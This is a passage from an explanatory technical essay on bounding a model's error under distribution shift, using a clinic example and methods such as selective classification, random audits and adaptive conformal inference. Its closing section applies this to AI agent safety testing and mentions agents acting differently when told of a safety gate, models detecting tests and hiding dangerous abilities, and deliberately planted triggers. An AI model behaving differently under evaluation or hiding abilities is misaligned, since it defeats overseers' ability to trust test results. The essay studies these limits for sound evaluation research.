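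Garg and colleagues prove that the restriction holds in a simple model with two features, one that determines the outcome and one that is only correlated with it. Thresholded confidence then gives the right accuracy however much the correlation changes, provided the feature that determines the outcome keeps the same distribution within each outcome. If that feature covers a narrower range in the target, the method can overestimate accuracy.

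Later tests on this kind of shift have been less favourable. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for label-free accuracy estimates, found that current methods fail on datasets where a strong misleading correlation defines the subpopulations. The failure did not occur when its developers tested five methods on each of seven picture categories separately, which removed that correlation. For thresholded confidence, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. A method based on agreement between models scored higher in all but one category.

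Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't give a bound on the error, because the estimates could put the cases in the right order while understating every error by 20 points. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several models, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists as one use for such estimates.

### Accuracy on the line

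Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that source and target accuracy rise together in a strong, regular pattern across a wide range of models. The pattern held for different architectures, training settings, amounts of data and training durations. Their datasets included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

To use the pattern for estimation, the analyst measures several existing models in both environments, plots target accuracy against source accuracy, and fits a line. The analyst then uses the line to predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The restriction is that the new model lies on the same line as the old ones.

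Fitting the line requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids needing them by using the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer, which depends only on inputs. On datasets where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow one with a similar slope. But two models at the new clinic agree equally often in the matching world and the reversed one, so agreement can't show which world is real.

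Miller and colleagues already reported exceptions, including some artificial image corruptions and a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Liu and colleagues found more in tabular data. They ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and calculated R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a line explains:

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to outcome probabilities | R² |
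|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

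The line fits well only in the last two rows, where changed inputs account for most of the fall. Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves by changing the mix of ages within California. Seven cases are few, but they suggest that the pattern is least reliable under the kind of shift that can't be detected from unlabelled inputs.

The correlation can even become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and they prove a lower bound on target error for a linear classifier under stated conditions. The clinics give a simple example of a different kind of reversal. The prescription classifier was more accurate than the marker model at both established clinics but far less accurate at the new one, so choosing between them by source accuracy would have meant choosing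 the worse model for the new clinic.

### After a check has passed

A passed check supports only the claim that particular data from a particular period did not contradict the restriction, and that the check would probably have detected a change of a stated size. For the test with 70 ranked patients, the report should include the test's chance of detecting a doubled disease rate among patients without the marker, which was about 14%. Readers can't tell from the p-value alone how likely a check was to detect a change.

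When labels are available, it is more useful to report the largest change that they still allow. Suppose the new clinic diagnoses 100 random patients without the marker and finds that five are sick, which matches the old rate of 5%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 10%. The analyst can use that limit in the bound, which then allows for the rate to double instead of assuming that it stayed the same.

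Claims based on label-free estimates need similar wording. Good results on past shifts support a claim about further shifts of the same kind, but the analyst has to explain why the next shift is of that kind. If the only evidence is that the new inputs look normal, the restriction on outcomes is still an assumption, and the analyst should report it as one.

When a restriction is false, the inputs and the model's confidence may look normal for months, and the failure appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes. Cai and colleagues cite a study of a sepsis model made by the software company Epic and used at hundreds of US hospitals. The study found that the model performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

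Partial follow-up can hide the failure for longer. Suppose the new clinic approved its model on the assumption of covariate shift, but the clinics really differ by the outbreak:

| | Expected under covariate shift | Actual, in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model calls sick | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those who are healthy | 10% | 2% |
| Share of the other patients who are sick | 5% | 22% |
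| Model's error | 7.5% | 11.9% |

Doctors will usually follow up the patients the model calls sick. Among these patients the model makes far fewer mistakes than promised, so the early feedback looks excellent. The extra errors are all among patients the model called healthy, and the clinic will find these errors only if those patients come back with symptoms or someone tests them anyway.

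## Working without a restriction: abstaining, collecting labels, using feedback

An analyst who can't defend any restriction on how the clinics differ can still have the model abstain on unfamiliar patients, have the clinic pay to diagnose a random sample of its patients, or have the clinic correct the predictions as outcomes arrive. Only the random sample gives a bound on the model's current error without an assumption about how outcomes depend on inputs.

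### Abstaining on single cases

A selective classifier applies a classifier h to inputs in a set S and abstains on all others. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues study what such a classifier can guarantee when the target inputs are arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary (*Beyond Perturbations*, 2020). Their learner gets n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target inputs. They assume that one fixed rule f, from a known class of VC dimension d, determines every outcome in both environments.

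The learner has to keep two quantities small:

- the rejection rate in the source, P(X ∉ S);
- the error in the target, Q(X ∈ S and h(X) ≠ f(X)).

PQ learning is the task of making the sum at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for all source and target input distributions and every f in the class. The definition limits abstentions in the source because no useful limit exists for the target. If no new patient resembles any old one, abstaining on all the new patients may be the only safe choice. The target rejection rate can exceed the source rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 30 percentage points at the clinic.

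The error is a share of all target patients, including those on whom the classifier abstains. A classifier that abstains on 90% of patients and is wrong about half of the rest therefore has an error of 5%.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits all the source labels.
2. Search the class for a rival c that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target inputs, counting only inputs that the classifier still accepts.
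3. Abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when no such rival exists.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule f also fits the source labels, so it is a possible rival. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target sample, the search would have found f and continued. Rejectron also never rejects a source case from its training sample, so it will rarely reject new ones.

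In the earlier example, every old patient's marker concentration was below 8 units or above 12, and only those above 12 were sick. If a third of the new clinic's patients are between 8 and 12, Rejectron finds two cut-offs that fit the old data but classify these patients differently, so it abstains on them.

The learner must see the target inputs before choosing where to abstain. Any imperfect classifier errs on some input, and an adversary can repeat that input until it makes up most of the target. An abstention rule fixed in advance can't adapt to this, but Rejectron can detect the cluster of repeated inputs.

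Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the target error is at most 2ε* and the source rejection rate at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For a single cut-off (d = 1) and δ = 0.05, 10,000 cases from each clinic give a target error of at most 18.7%, and a million from each give 2.2%. Part of this error is unavoidable. Without a shift, a learner's error in this setting falls roughly in proportion to d/n, but provably no PQ learner can improve on the order of √(d/n) for every class. Label noise can raise the error further. If the best shared rule errs on a fraction η of cases in each environment, no learner can guarantee a sum of errors and rejections below the order of √η, so 1% noise can lead to a sum of around 10%, up to a constant factor.

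In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters. They then either mixed capitals into the test set or filled it with copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. A variant of Rejectron that needs no labels kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the capitals and the copies.

The guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result because the fixed rule f strongly restricts outcomes. Suppose the marker had determined the disease perfectly at the old clinic. Both marker results occurred there, so only one rule fits the data and Rejectron never abstains. If the new laboratory reverses its codes, f changes and the classifier is wrong about everyone. Goldwasser and colleagues state the assumption openly and think it suits the detection of illegal images, where legality under US law depends only on the image itself. They note that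 f changes if the law does.

Abstaining also shifts work to doctors, and it affects the patients least like those in the source data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the training data under-represent a group, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned people, because abstaining more often for some groups than for others can itself do harm.

### Rejecting the whole target

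A learner can also make one decision about the whole environment. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, the learner sees source labels and target inputs and either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

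- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness prevents the learner from rejecting everything. But it requires acceptance only when the inputs haven't changed, so a learner that rejects after every harmless change still satisfies the definition.

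Testing whether two distributions are equal can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Klivans and colleagues avoid this by comparing only moments, which are averages of products of input variables. In outline, their general algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate the target average of every product of up to 2k input variables, counting repeats, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from its source value.
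2. Otherwise, fit the polynomial of degree k that best predicts the source labels, with outcomes coded as 1 and −1.
3. Accept, and classify each case by the sign of the polynomial.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on the moments the learner has checked. Two polynomials that are close on the source are therefore close on the target too. The true rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof requires two polynomials of degree k, one never above the rule and one never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. The gap is then small on the target too, and the true rule still lies between them there.

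This works for linear classifiers, decision trees and some other classes when the source inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent fair coin flips. The target inputs can have any distribution. For some classes, certifying takes much more computation than learning alone. Known algorithms can learn convex sets from normally distributed inputs in time roughly exponential in the square root of the number of variables, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any testable learner needs time exponential in the number of variables.

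### What the certificate leaves open

Like PQ learning, the soundness condition above assumes a fixed rule for the outcomes. When no rule in the class fits both environments perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a target error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the shared-model error. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. They note that the older divergence bounds already imply a learner with error 2λ + ε, given unlimited computing time. Their advance is computational, because every known way of calculating those divergences takes exponential time, even for linear classifiers.

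At the new clinic, a moment test would compare a marker rate of 50% with one of 20% and reject, leaving the clinic with no classifier. If the new clinic's marker rate had instead been 20% and its outcomes reversed, so that exactly the patients without the marker were sick, the inputs would match. The learner would then accept and return the model that follows the marker, which would be wrong about every patient. Of the four functions of the marker, the reversed one would have the lowest combined error, 94% at the old clinic plus 0% at the new one, so λ would be 94%. A common form of the guarantee adds λ to the lowest source error in the class, and here it would allow an error of 94% + 6% = 100%. The guarantee would hold, but the clinic could not tell from the data that λ was so large.

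*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number. If the learner accepts, the root mean squared error on the target is at most the lowest source error in the class plus λ plus ε. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial when the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further regularity condition. For deeper networks with general activations, the running time is exponential in a quantity that grows like k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With 100 units, depth 3 and ε = 0.1, that quantity is about 40,000, so the method is far from being able to certify a large modern network. The paper also proves that some bound on the size of the target outcomes is necessary, even though the target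 inputs are unrestricted.

Abstaining on single patients looks more demanding than rejecting a whole clinic. One direction is easy: run a selective learner, count how often it abstains in the target, and reject the clinic if the rate is too high. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the other direction for learners that must work with any source distribution. Their construction runs the whole-target learner and uses its decision:

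- If it accepts, the selective classifier uses the returned model and abstains on nobody.
- If it rejects, the rejection is evidence that the two samples differ. From it they build a weak test that guesses, slightly better than chance, which environment a single case came from.

The method combines many weak tests to split the inputs into three kinds of region. The learner accepts in some regions, and the classifier abstains in those where nearly all cases come from the target. The remaining regions contain almost no target cases, so predictions there have little effect on the target error. The total target error is at most 2ε.

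The equivalence also applies to negative results. Selective learning of linear classifiers was already known to be at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in computational learning theory, so the same is true of testable learning of linear classifiers without assumptions on the source inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears if, before seeing the target, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. But the rule that determines those labels must still hold at the new clinic.

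### A sharper benchmark and its price

When source and target are identical, λ is twice the lowest error in the class, so the guarantee of λ plus the lowest source error is three times what ordinary learning achieves. At the old clinic that is 18% instead of 6%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term. He defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a model f as

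M(f) = max over h in H of [Q(f(X) ≠ h(X)) − R_P(h)].

It is small if every candidate h disagrees with f on the target no more often than h is wrong on the source. Source labels and target inputs are enough to calculate it. Let h* be the model that attains λ. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(f(X) ≠ h*(X))

= λ + Q(f(X) ≠ h*(X)) − R_P(h*)

≤ λ + M(f).

For the clinic's model, the candidate that labels everyone healthy gives the maximum. Its predictions differ from the model's on 50% of the new patients, and its source error is 22%, so M is 50% − 22% = 28%.

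| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 13.5% | 17.9% | 72% |
| Earlier bound, with the divergence | 49.5% | 53.9% | 108% |
| Bound with M | 41.5% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Model's actual error | 7.5% | 11.9% | 100% |

The new bound is eight points lower in every column and exact in the reversed world, but it still contains λ. An analyst willing to assume that λ is at most 13.5% can get a better result, 7.5%, from the earlier calculation.

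Training a model to minimise M can make it less accurate. At the new clinic, the lowest possible M is 11%, achieved by a predictor that labels a random 66% of patients with the marker as sick and everyone else as healthy. Switching to this predictor lowers the bound under covariate shift from 41.5% to 24.5% but raises the actual error from 7.5% to 21.1%. The bound falls because the predictor limits the error on target distributions that may never occur.

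### A random audit of the new clinic

A target audit measures the missing quantity directly. Suppose the new clinic picks 400 patients at random, obtains a diagnosis for each of them, and finds that the model was wrong about 48. The estimated error is 12%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of

0.12 + √(ln 20 / 800) = 18.1%.

Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution, which gives a tighter limit. The exact binomial limit is 15.0%, the error rate at which 48 or fewer mistakes in 400 patients would have a probability of 5%.

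This limit holds however the clinics differ, even in the reversed world. If the clinic only needs to show that the error is at most 20%, as in the earlier example, a smaller audit may be enough. For example, 12 mistakes in 100 patients give an exact limit of 18.7%.

Extreme failures take even fewer labels to detect. In the reversed world, the first ten diagnoses would all contradict the model. If the model's error were 50% or less, the probability of ten contradictions in a row would be at most 1 in 1,024.

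The calculation requires the clinic to choose patients at random. Picking only those who return with symptoms, or only those the model called sick, doesn't meet this requirement. Even a random sample can become unrepresentative if patients drop out. Suppose the clinic picks 440 patients and 40 of them never get a diagnosis. They may have missed their appointments because they felt well, or because they were too ill to travel. To keep the guarantee, the analyst can count all 40 as mistakes. That gives 88 mistakes in 440 and raises the exact limit to 23.4%, which is too high to support the 20% claim. Money may therefore be better spent on reaching those 40 patients than on enlarging the sample.

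An audit's limit applies only to the distribution from which the clinic drew the patients at the time of the audit. If the joint distribution later moves by a total variation distance of at most r, the limit becomes 15.0% + r, and the analyst is again relying on a radius.

### Auditing every class

An average can hide a class that the model handles badly. Han and colleagues, whose impossibility result concerned prediction sets that must cover every class, also give an audit that provides the missing information. For each class it works as follows:

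1. Take the m labelled target cases whose true outcome is that class, and sort them by score, where a high score means a poor fit with the model.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K), where K is the number of classes.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off. If no k satisfies the condition, set the cut-off to infinity.

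The cut-off is too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below the correct cut-off. Each score falls below it with probability at most 1 − α, so step 2 limits the chance of this error. Summing these chances over all classes shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class has coverage of at least 1 − α. This holds for any target distribution.

A finite cut-off exists only if (1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K), which means

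m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

For 10 classes, 90% coverage and 90% confidence, this is ln 200 / ln(1/0.9) = 50.3, so each class needs at least 51 labels. With exactly 51, the cut-off is the highest of the 51 scores. Half of δ in this formula goes to a separate guarantee that the cut-offs are not much too high. An analyst who wanted only coverage could use δ/K in step 2 and would need 44 labels per class.

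| Classes | Coverage | Confidence | Minimum labels per class | Total if collected evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the clinic) | 95% | 95% | 86 | 172 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 51 | 510 |
| 60 | 90% | 95% | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 90% | 95% | 91 | 31,395 |

These minimums buy a finite cut-off, not an efficient one. In a controlled study with a coverage target of 90%, average coverage was 98% with 50 labels, 95% with 100 and 94% with 200, so the sets were larger than necessary. To bring every cut-off within ε of the correct one, Han and colleagues prove that the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

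K log K / ε²

at a fixed confidence level, and that their audit achieves this rate if the scores are not too sparse near the correct cut-offs. Halving ε takes four times as many labels. Going from 10 classes to 100 takes about 20 times as many: ten times the classes, and twice the labels for each because all the cut-offs must be right at once.

The clinic can't choose patients by diagnosis before it has diagnosed them, so collecting enough labels for a rare class takes more diagnoses. If only 2% of patients were sick, finding 86 sick patients would take about 4,300 diagnoses. Han and colleagues drew 31,395 labels at random in a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. That would have been enough to make every cut-off finite if the labels had been split evenly among the classes, but on average 59% of the cut-offs were still infinite.

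Their experiments on real data show when an audit is worth doing. One used recordings of 60 human actions performed by people who did not appear in the source data. Using source data to set a separate cut-off for each action gave average coverage of 79% over the six worst-covered actions. Ordinary conformal calibration with 19 target labels per action did slightly worse, at 76%, and returned larger sets. It overtook the source cut-offs at around 42 labels per action. The audit, which guarantees coverage for all 60 actions together, returned sets 4.4 times as large as ordinary target calibration at 79 labels per action and 2.3 times as large at 149. A small set of target labels can therefore be less useful than a large set of source labels when the shift is mild, but the analyst can't know that it is mild without target labels.

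Separate source cut-offs were a less reliable substitute on other data. On small photographs corrupted by noise, they raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%. For a classifier calibrated on sketches and used on photographs, they raised that coverage from 46% to 62%, but lowered average coverage over the worst tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the sets.

### How many source labels replace a target label

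An audit evaluates a fixed model, and source labels contribute nothing to it. They can still help a developer who wants to train a better model for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, ask how low the target error can be with n_P source labels and n_Q target labels. Their answer depends on a number ρ, the transfer exponent. Write E_P(h) and E_Q(h) for the amounts by which h's source and target errors exceed the lowest in the class. The exponent is a ρ for which

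E_Q(h) ≤ C · E_P(h)^(1/ρ) for every h in the class,

with some constant C. A small ρ means that any model close to the best on the source is also close to the best on the target.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) treats n_P source labels as equivalent to n_P^(1/ρ) target labels. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels are as useful as 10,000 target labels if ρ = 1, 100 if ρ = 2, and 10 if ρ = 4. If ρ is below 1, source labels are more useful than target labels. This can happen when the source has more cases near the boundary between the classes, where labels are most informative.

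Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider whether to buy source or target labels when their prices differ. If ρ = 2, matching 400 target labels takes 160,000 source labels. Even if each source label cost a fiftieth as much as a target label, the source labels would cost eight times as much in total.

Assuming a finite exponent ρ is another restriction. Redko and colleagues list the result as assuming a relaxed form of covariate shift and a condition on label noise. In the reversed world, the model that follows the marker has no excess error at the old clinic and the maximum possible at the new one, so no finite ρ exists and the old labels don't help at the new clinic. A developer without target labels can't check ρ, because it depends on target outcomes.

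### Correcting predictions as outcomes arrive

An audit takes place once, but the new clinic may keep changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for cases that arrive in sequence, where the true outcome becomes known after each prediction. The aim is a long-run miss rate of α. The method keeps a working level α_t and builds the prediction set for case t as if the allowed miss rate were α_t. It then updates the level:

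α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level and so widens the next set. A hit raises the level slightly. With α = 0.05, a miss moves the level 19 times as far as a hit, so the two balance at one miss in 20.

The long-run bound needs no probability distribution at all. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next case is a hit and the level rises. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates for T cases gives

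α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses),

and dividing by γT gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. With α = α_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the miss rate is at most 14.6% after 1,000 patients and 6.0% after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets change more abruptly from one patient to the next.

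The impossibility result doesn't apply here, because the method uses target outcomes. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the method's guarantee weaker than those of other conformal methods, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

Suppose the method at the clinic takes its cut-offs from the old clinic's scores, and the disease matches the marker exactly for the first 370 patients. Every prediction set is correct, and the level rises from 0.05 to 0.235, by which point each set contains a single outcome. Then the laboratory reverses its codes. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0095, and the sets don't widen until the level drops below 0.06, so the next 19 patients all get a wrong answer. The miss rate over all 389 patients is still 4.9%, within the 5% target, even though every prediction after the reversal was wrong.

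If the reversal lasts, the method restores coverage by giving nearly every patient the set {disease, no disease}. It adjusts only the cut-off, so it can't adapt the model to the changed codes. Because coverage returns to 95%, a clinic also has to track the size of the sets to notice the problem.

### Late and missing outcomes

The update needs outcomes soon after the predictions. If a diagnosis takes three months and the clinic sees 50 patients a week, about 650 patients receive predictions before the first correction. The long-run bound does not limit the harm to those patients, because the method counts a mistake only after it has happened. That may be acceptable when each mistake does little harm and can be reversed, but not when a single one can be fatal.

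Missing outcomes are more dangerous than late ones. Suppose doctors follow up only patients whose prediction set includes "disease", and the clinic records the predictions for everyone else as correct. A sick patient with the set {no disease} is then recorded as correctly predicted, so the level rises when it should fall, and later sets become narrower. The real miss rate can therefore grow while the recorded one stays on target.

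Regular random audits avoid this problem, because the clinic chooses the patients without regard to the prediction. Suppose it diagnoses 100 random patients every month and raises an alarm if the model was wrong about 20 or more of them. If the error rate stays at 12%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% each month and 16% over a year. If the error rate rises to 20%, the first audit after the change has a 54% chance of catching it.

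The clinic may also want an upper limit on the error in each month. For one audit of 100 patients, Hoeffding's inequality adds 12.2 percentage points to the observed error at 95% confidence. The margin rises to 16.6 points if all twelve monthly limits must hold together with the same confidence. A complete reversal would trigger the alarm at the first audit after it, but by then the clinic would have used the model on every patient seen since the change.

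## From safety tests of an AI system to its safety in use

Suppose the new clinic also wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to answer patients' messages and order repeat prescriptions. A random audit would measure how often the agent harms patients, but only after the clinic had started using it. The clinic has to decide whether to start using it based on safety tests, so it needs a way to infer the harm rate in use from the harm rate in the tests.

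Here X is the situation the agent meets: the message, the patient's record, the tools and anything else the agent can read. Y is 1 if harm follows and 0 if not. The source P is the evaluation and the target Q is deployment. The loss is Y itself, so target risk is the harm rate in use. Unlike the diagnostic model, the agent affects the outcome through its actions. Write π(a|x) for the probability that it takes action a in situation x. Then

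Q(Y = 1) = Σ q(x) π(a|x) q(harm|x, a),

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. All three factors can differ between the tests and deployment.

New situations change q(x). Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

The same action can also have different consequences in use than in testing, which changes q(harm|x, a). In the clinic's tests, the agent's orders go to a dummy pharmacy, so a wrong dose harms nobody. Real evaluations rely on similar barriers, and these can fail. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. An action that is harmless in a sealed environment can do damage when the environment connects to outside systems. This is a conditional shift caused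 by a missing variable, namely whether the system receiving the action is real.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it can detect signs of testing or supervision. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) told an agent about a safety gate on its actions, and 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort. That was more than predicted from their records of runs without the announcement.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

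Srivastava asks how well anyone can estimate the harm rate in use if a dangerous condition hardly ever occurs in the tests. Suppose one test message in 10,000 is in a certain language, but 10% of the clinic's patients write in it. A safe agent that never does harm has a harm rate of 0% in use, while an unsafe agent that harms every patient who writes in that language, and nobody else, has a rate of 10%.

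If the clinic draws 1,000 test messages at random, the chance that none is in that language is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. Both agents then produce the same test results, and no method can tell them apart. Write ε for the frequency of the condition in tests, δ for its frequency in use, L for the difference in harm rate between cases with and without the condition, and m for the number of tests. Srivastava proves that for every estimator, the average error for at least one of the two agents is at least

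(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m = (0.1 × 1/4) × 0.905,

or about 2.3 percentage points.

The 4 in this formula could be replaced by a 2. When the tests miss the language, the estimator's errors for the two agents add up to at least 10 points, whatever number it gives. The average error is therefore at least 5 points in those cases, and at least 0.905 × 5 = 4.5 points overall.

The argument from the matching and reversed worlds applies to the upper bound the clinic needs. Even for the safe agent, a bound with 95% confidence can fall below 10% at most 14.5% of the time. This limit is the sum of the 5% chance that the bound is allowed to be wrong and the 9.5% chance that the set of tests includes the language. The clinic would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including the language at least once.

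These results apply to testers who draw their cases at random. A tester who suspects the language can write messages in it. Srivastava has a separate bound for testers who choose each case based on earlier results, but with the same numbers it guarantees an error of only about 0.002 points. In the proof, the condition is hidden at random, so on average it is no more common in use than in tests. A third result covers conditions that the holder of a secret key can produce but that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester without the key can find. That describes a deliberately planted trigger, and the proof gives no reason to expect ordinary training to create one.

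The paper is a single-author preprint. Its proof for random tests is short and easy to check. A later section proposes estimating harm with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags when the condition is active, but the formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes are wrong in general. Suppose the condition is active in 10% of cases and always leads to harm, nothing else causes harm, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition is active. Even with unlimited data, the formulas give a harm rate of 1.2% instead of 10%.

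### How much a clean test result supports

A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security company research group APIsec Research Labs, calculates what can be concluded when such a test finds no harmful output. If 299 trials produce none, they exclude a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This is the same arithmetic that required 299 successful environments to cover 99% of a population.

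Rarer harms need many more trials. The last column below uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests.

| Harm rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. For example, a report of "no harmful outputs" in 520 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics behind this is old.

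The trials also have to be independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes an unsafe model more likely to pass without a failure.

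Whether a test counts prompts or responses also matters. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

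Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team gets harmful output from 90% of models known to be unsafe and from 10% of acceptable ones. If a full attempt on a new model fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A hundred prompts within that attempt count as one trial, because the attackers base each prompt on earlier responses. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would not be evidence of safety. To measure the 90% rate, the team needs a reference model with the dangerous ability. The factor of nine is too large if the new model detects the test and hides the ability while the reference model does not.

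These calculations concern the harm rate under P, the test distribution. Kaur states that without an assumption linking tests to deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in use, because harmful situations could be extremely rare in the tests and make up almost all of deployment. The restrictions from earlier sections can supply that assumption. If 299 clean trials limit the harm rate in tests to 1%, and no combination of situation and outcome is more than 2.5 times as common in use, the harm rate in use is at most 2.5%. If instead the total variation distance is at most 0.3, the limit is 31%. In the rare-language example, the ratio is already 1,000, so the ratio bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

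Some evidence suggests that the link between safety tests and safety in use needs to be justified. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows that the collections don't resemble ordinary use, but they may still resemble the requests of real attackers, for which Kaur found no large public collection. An analyst also can't put the similarity scores into either bound, because they are neither density ratios nor total variation distances.

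### An interval for conditions nobody tested

If testers record the conditions of each test, they can separate what the tests cover from what they leave out. Zhao, Xu and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour depends only on a recorded condition z and on randomness of its own. Let h(z) be the harm rate under condition z, which must also be the same in tests and in use. Let U be the set of conditions that occur in use but never in the tests. Then

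Q(Y = 1) = Σ over tested z of q(z) h(z) + Σ over z in U of q(z) h(z).

The tests determine h(z) in the first sum, so an analyst who also knows how common each condition is in use can calculate that sum's value, c. The second sum is unknown, as the error on patients with unreadable marker tests was, and can be anywhere from 0 to Q(U), the probability of meeting an untested condition in use. The harm rate in use therefore lies between c and c + Q(U).

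Suppose the clinic's tests contained no messages at all in the language that 10% of its patients use:

| Condition | Share of tests | Share of messages in use | Harm rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested language, one drug | 80% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Tested language, several drugs | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| Untested language | 0% | 10% | Unknown |

The overall harm rate in the tests is 0.8%. Reweighting the first two rows gives c = 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.9%, so the harm rate in use lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. Because the clinic knows which language is missing, 299 tests in that language would be more useful than 30,000 random ones. If all 299 were clean, the upper end would fall to about 1%, leaving aside sampling error in the other two rows.

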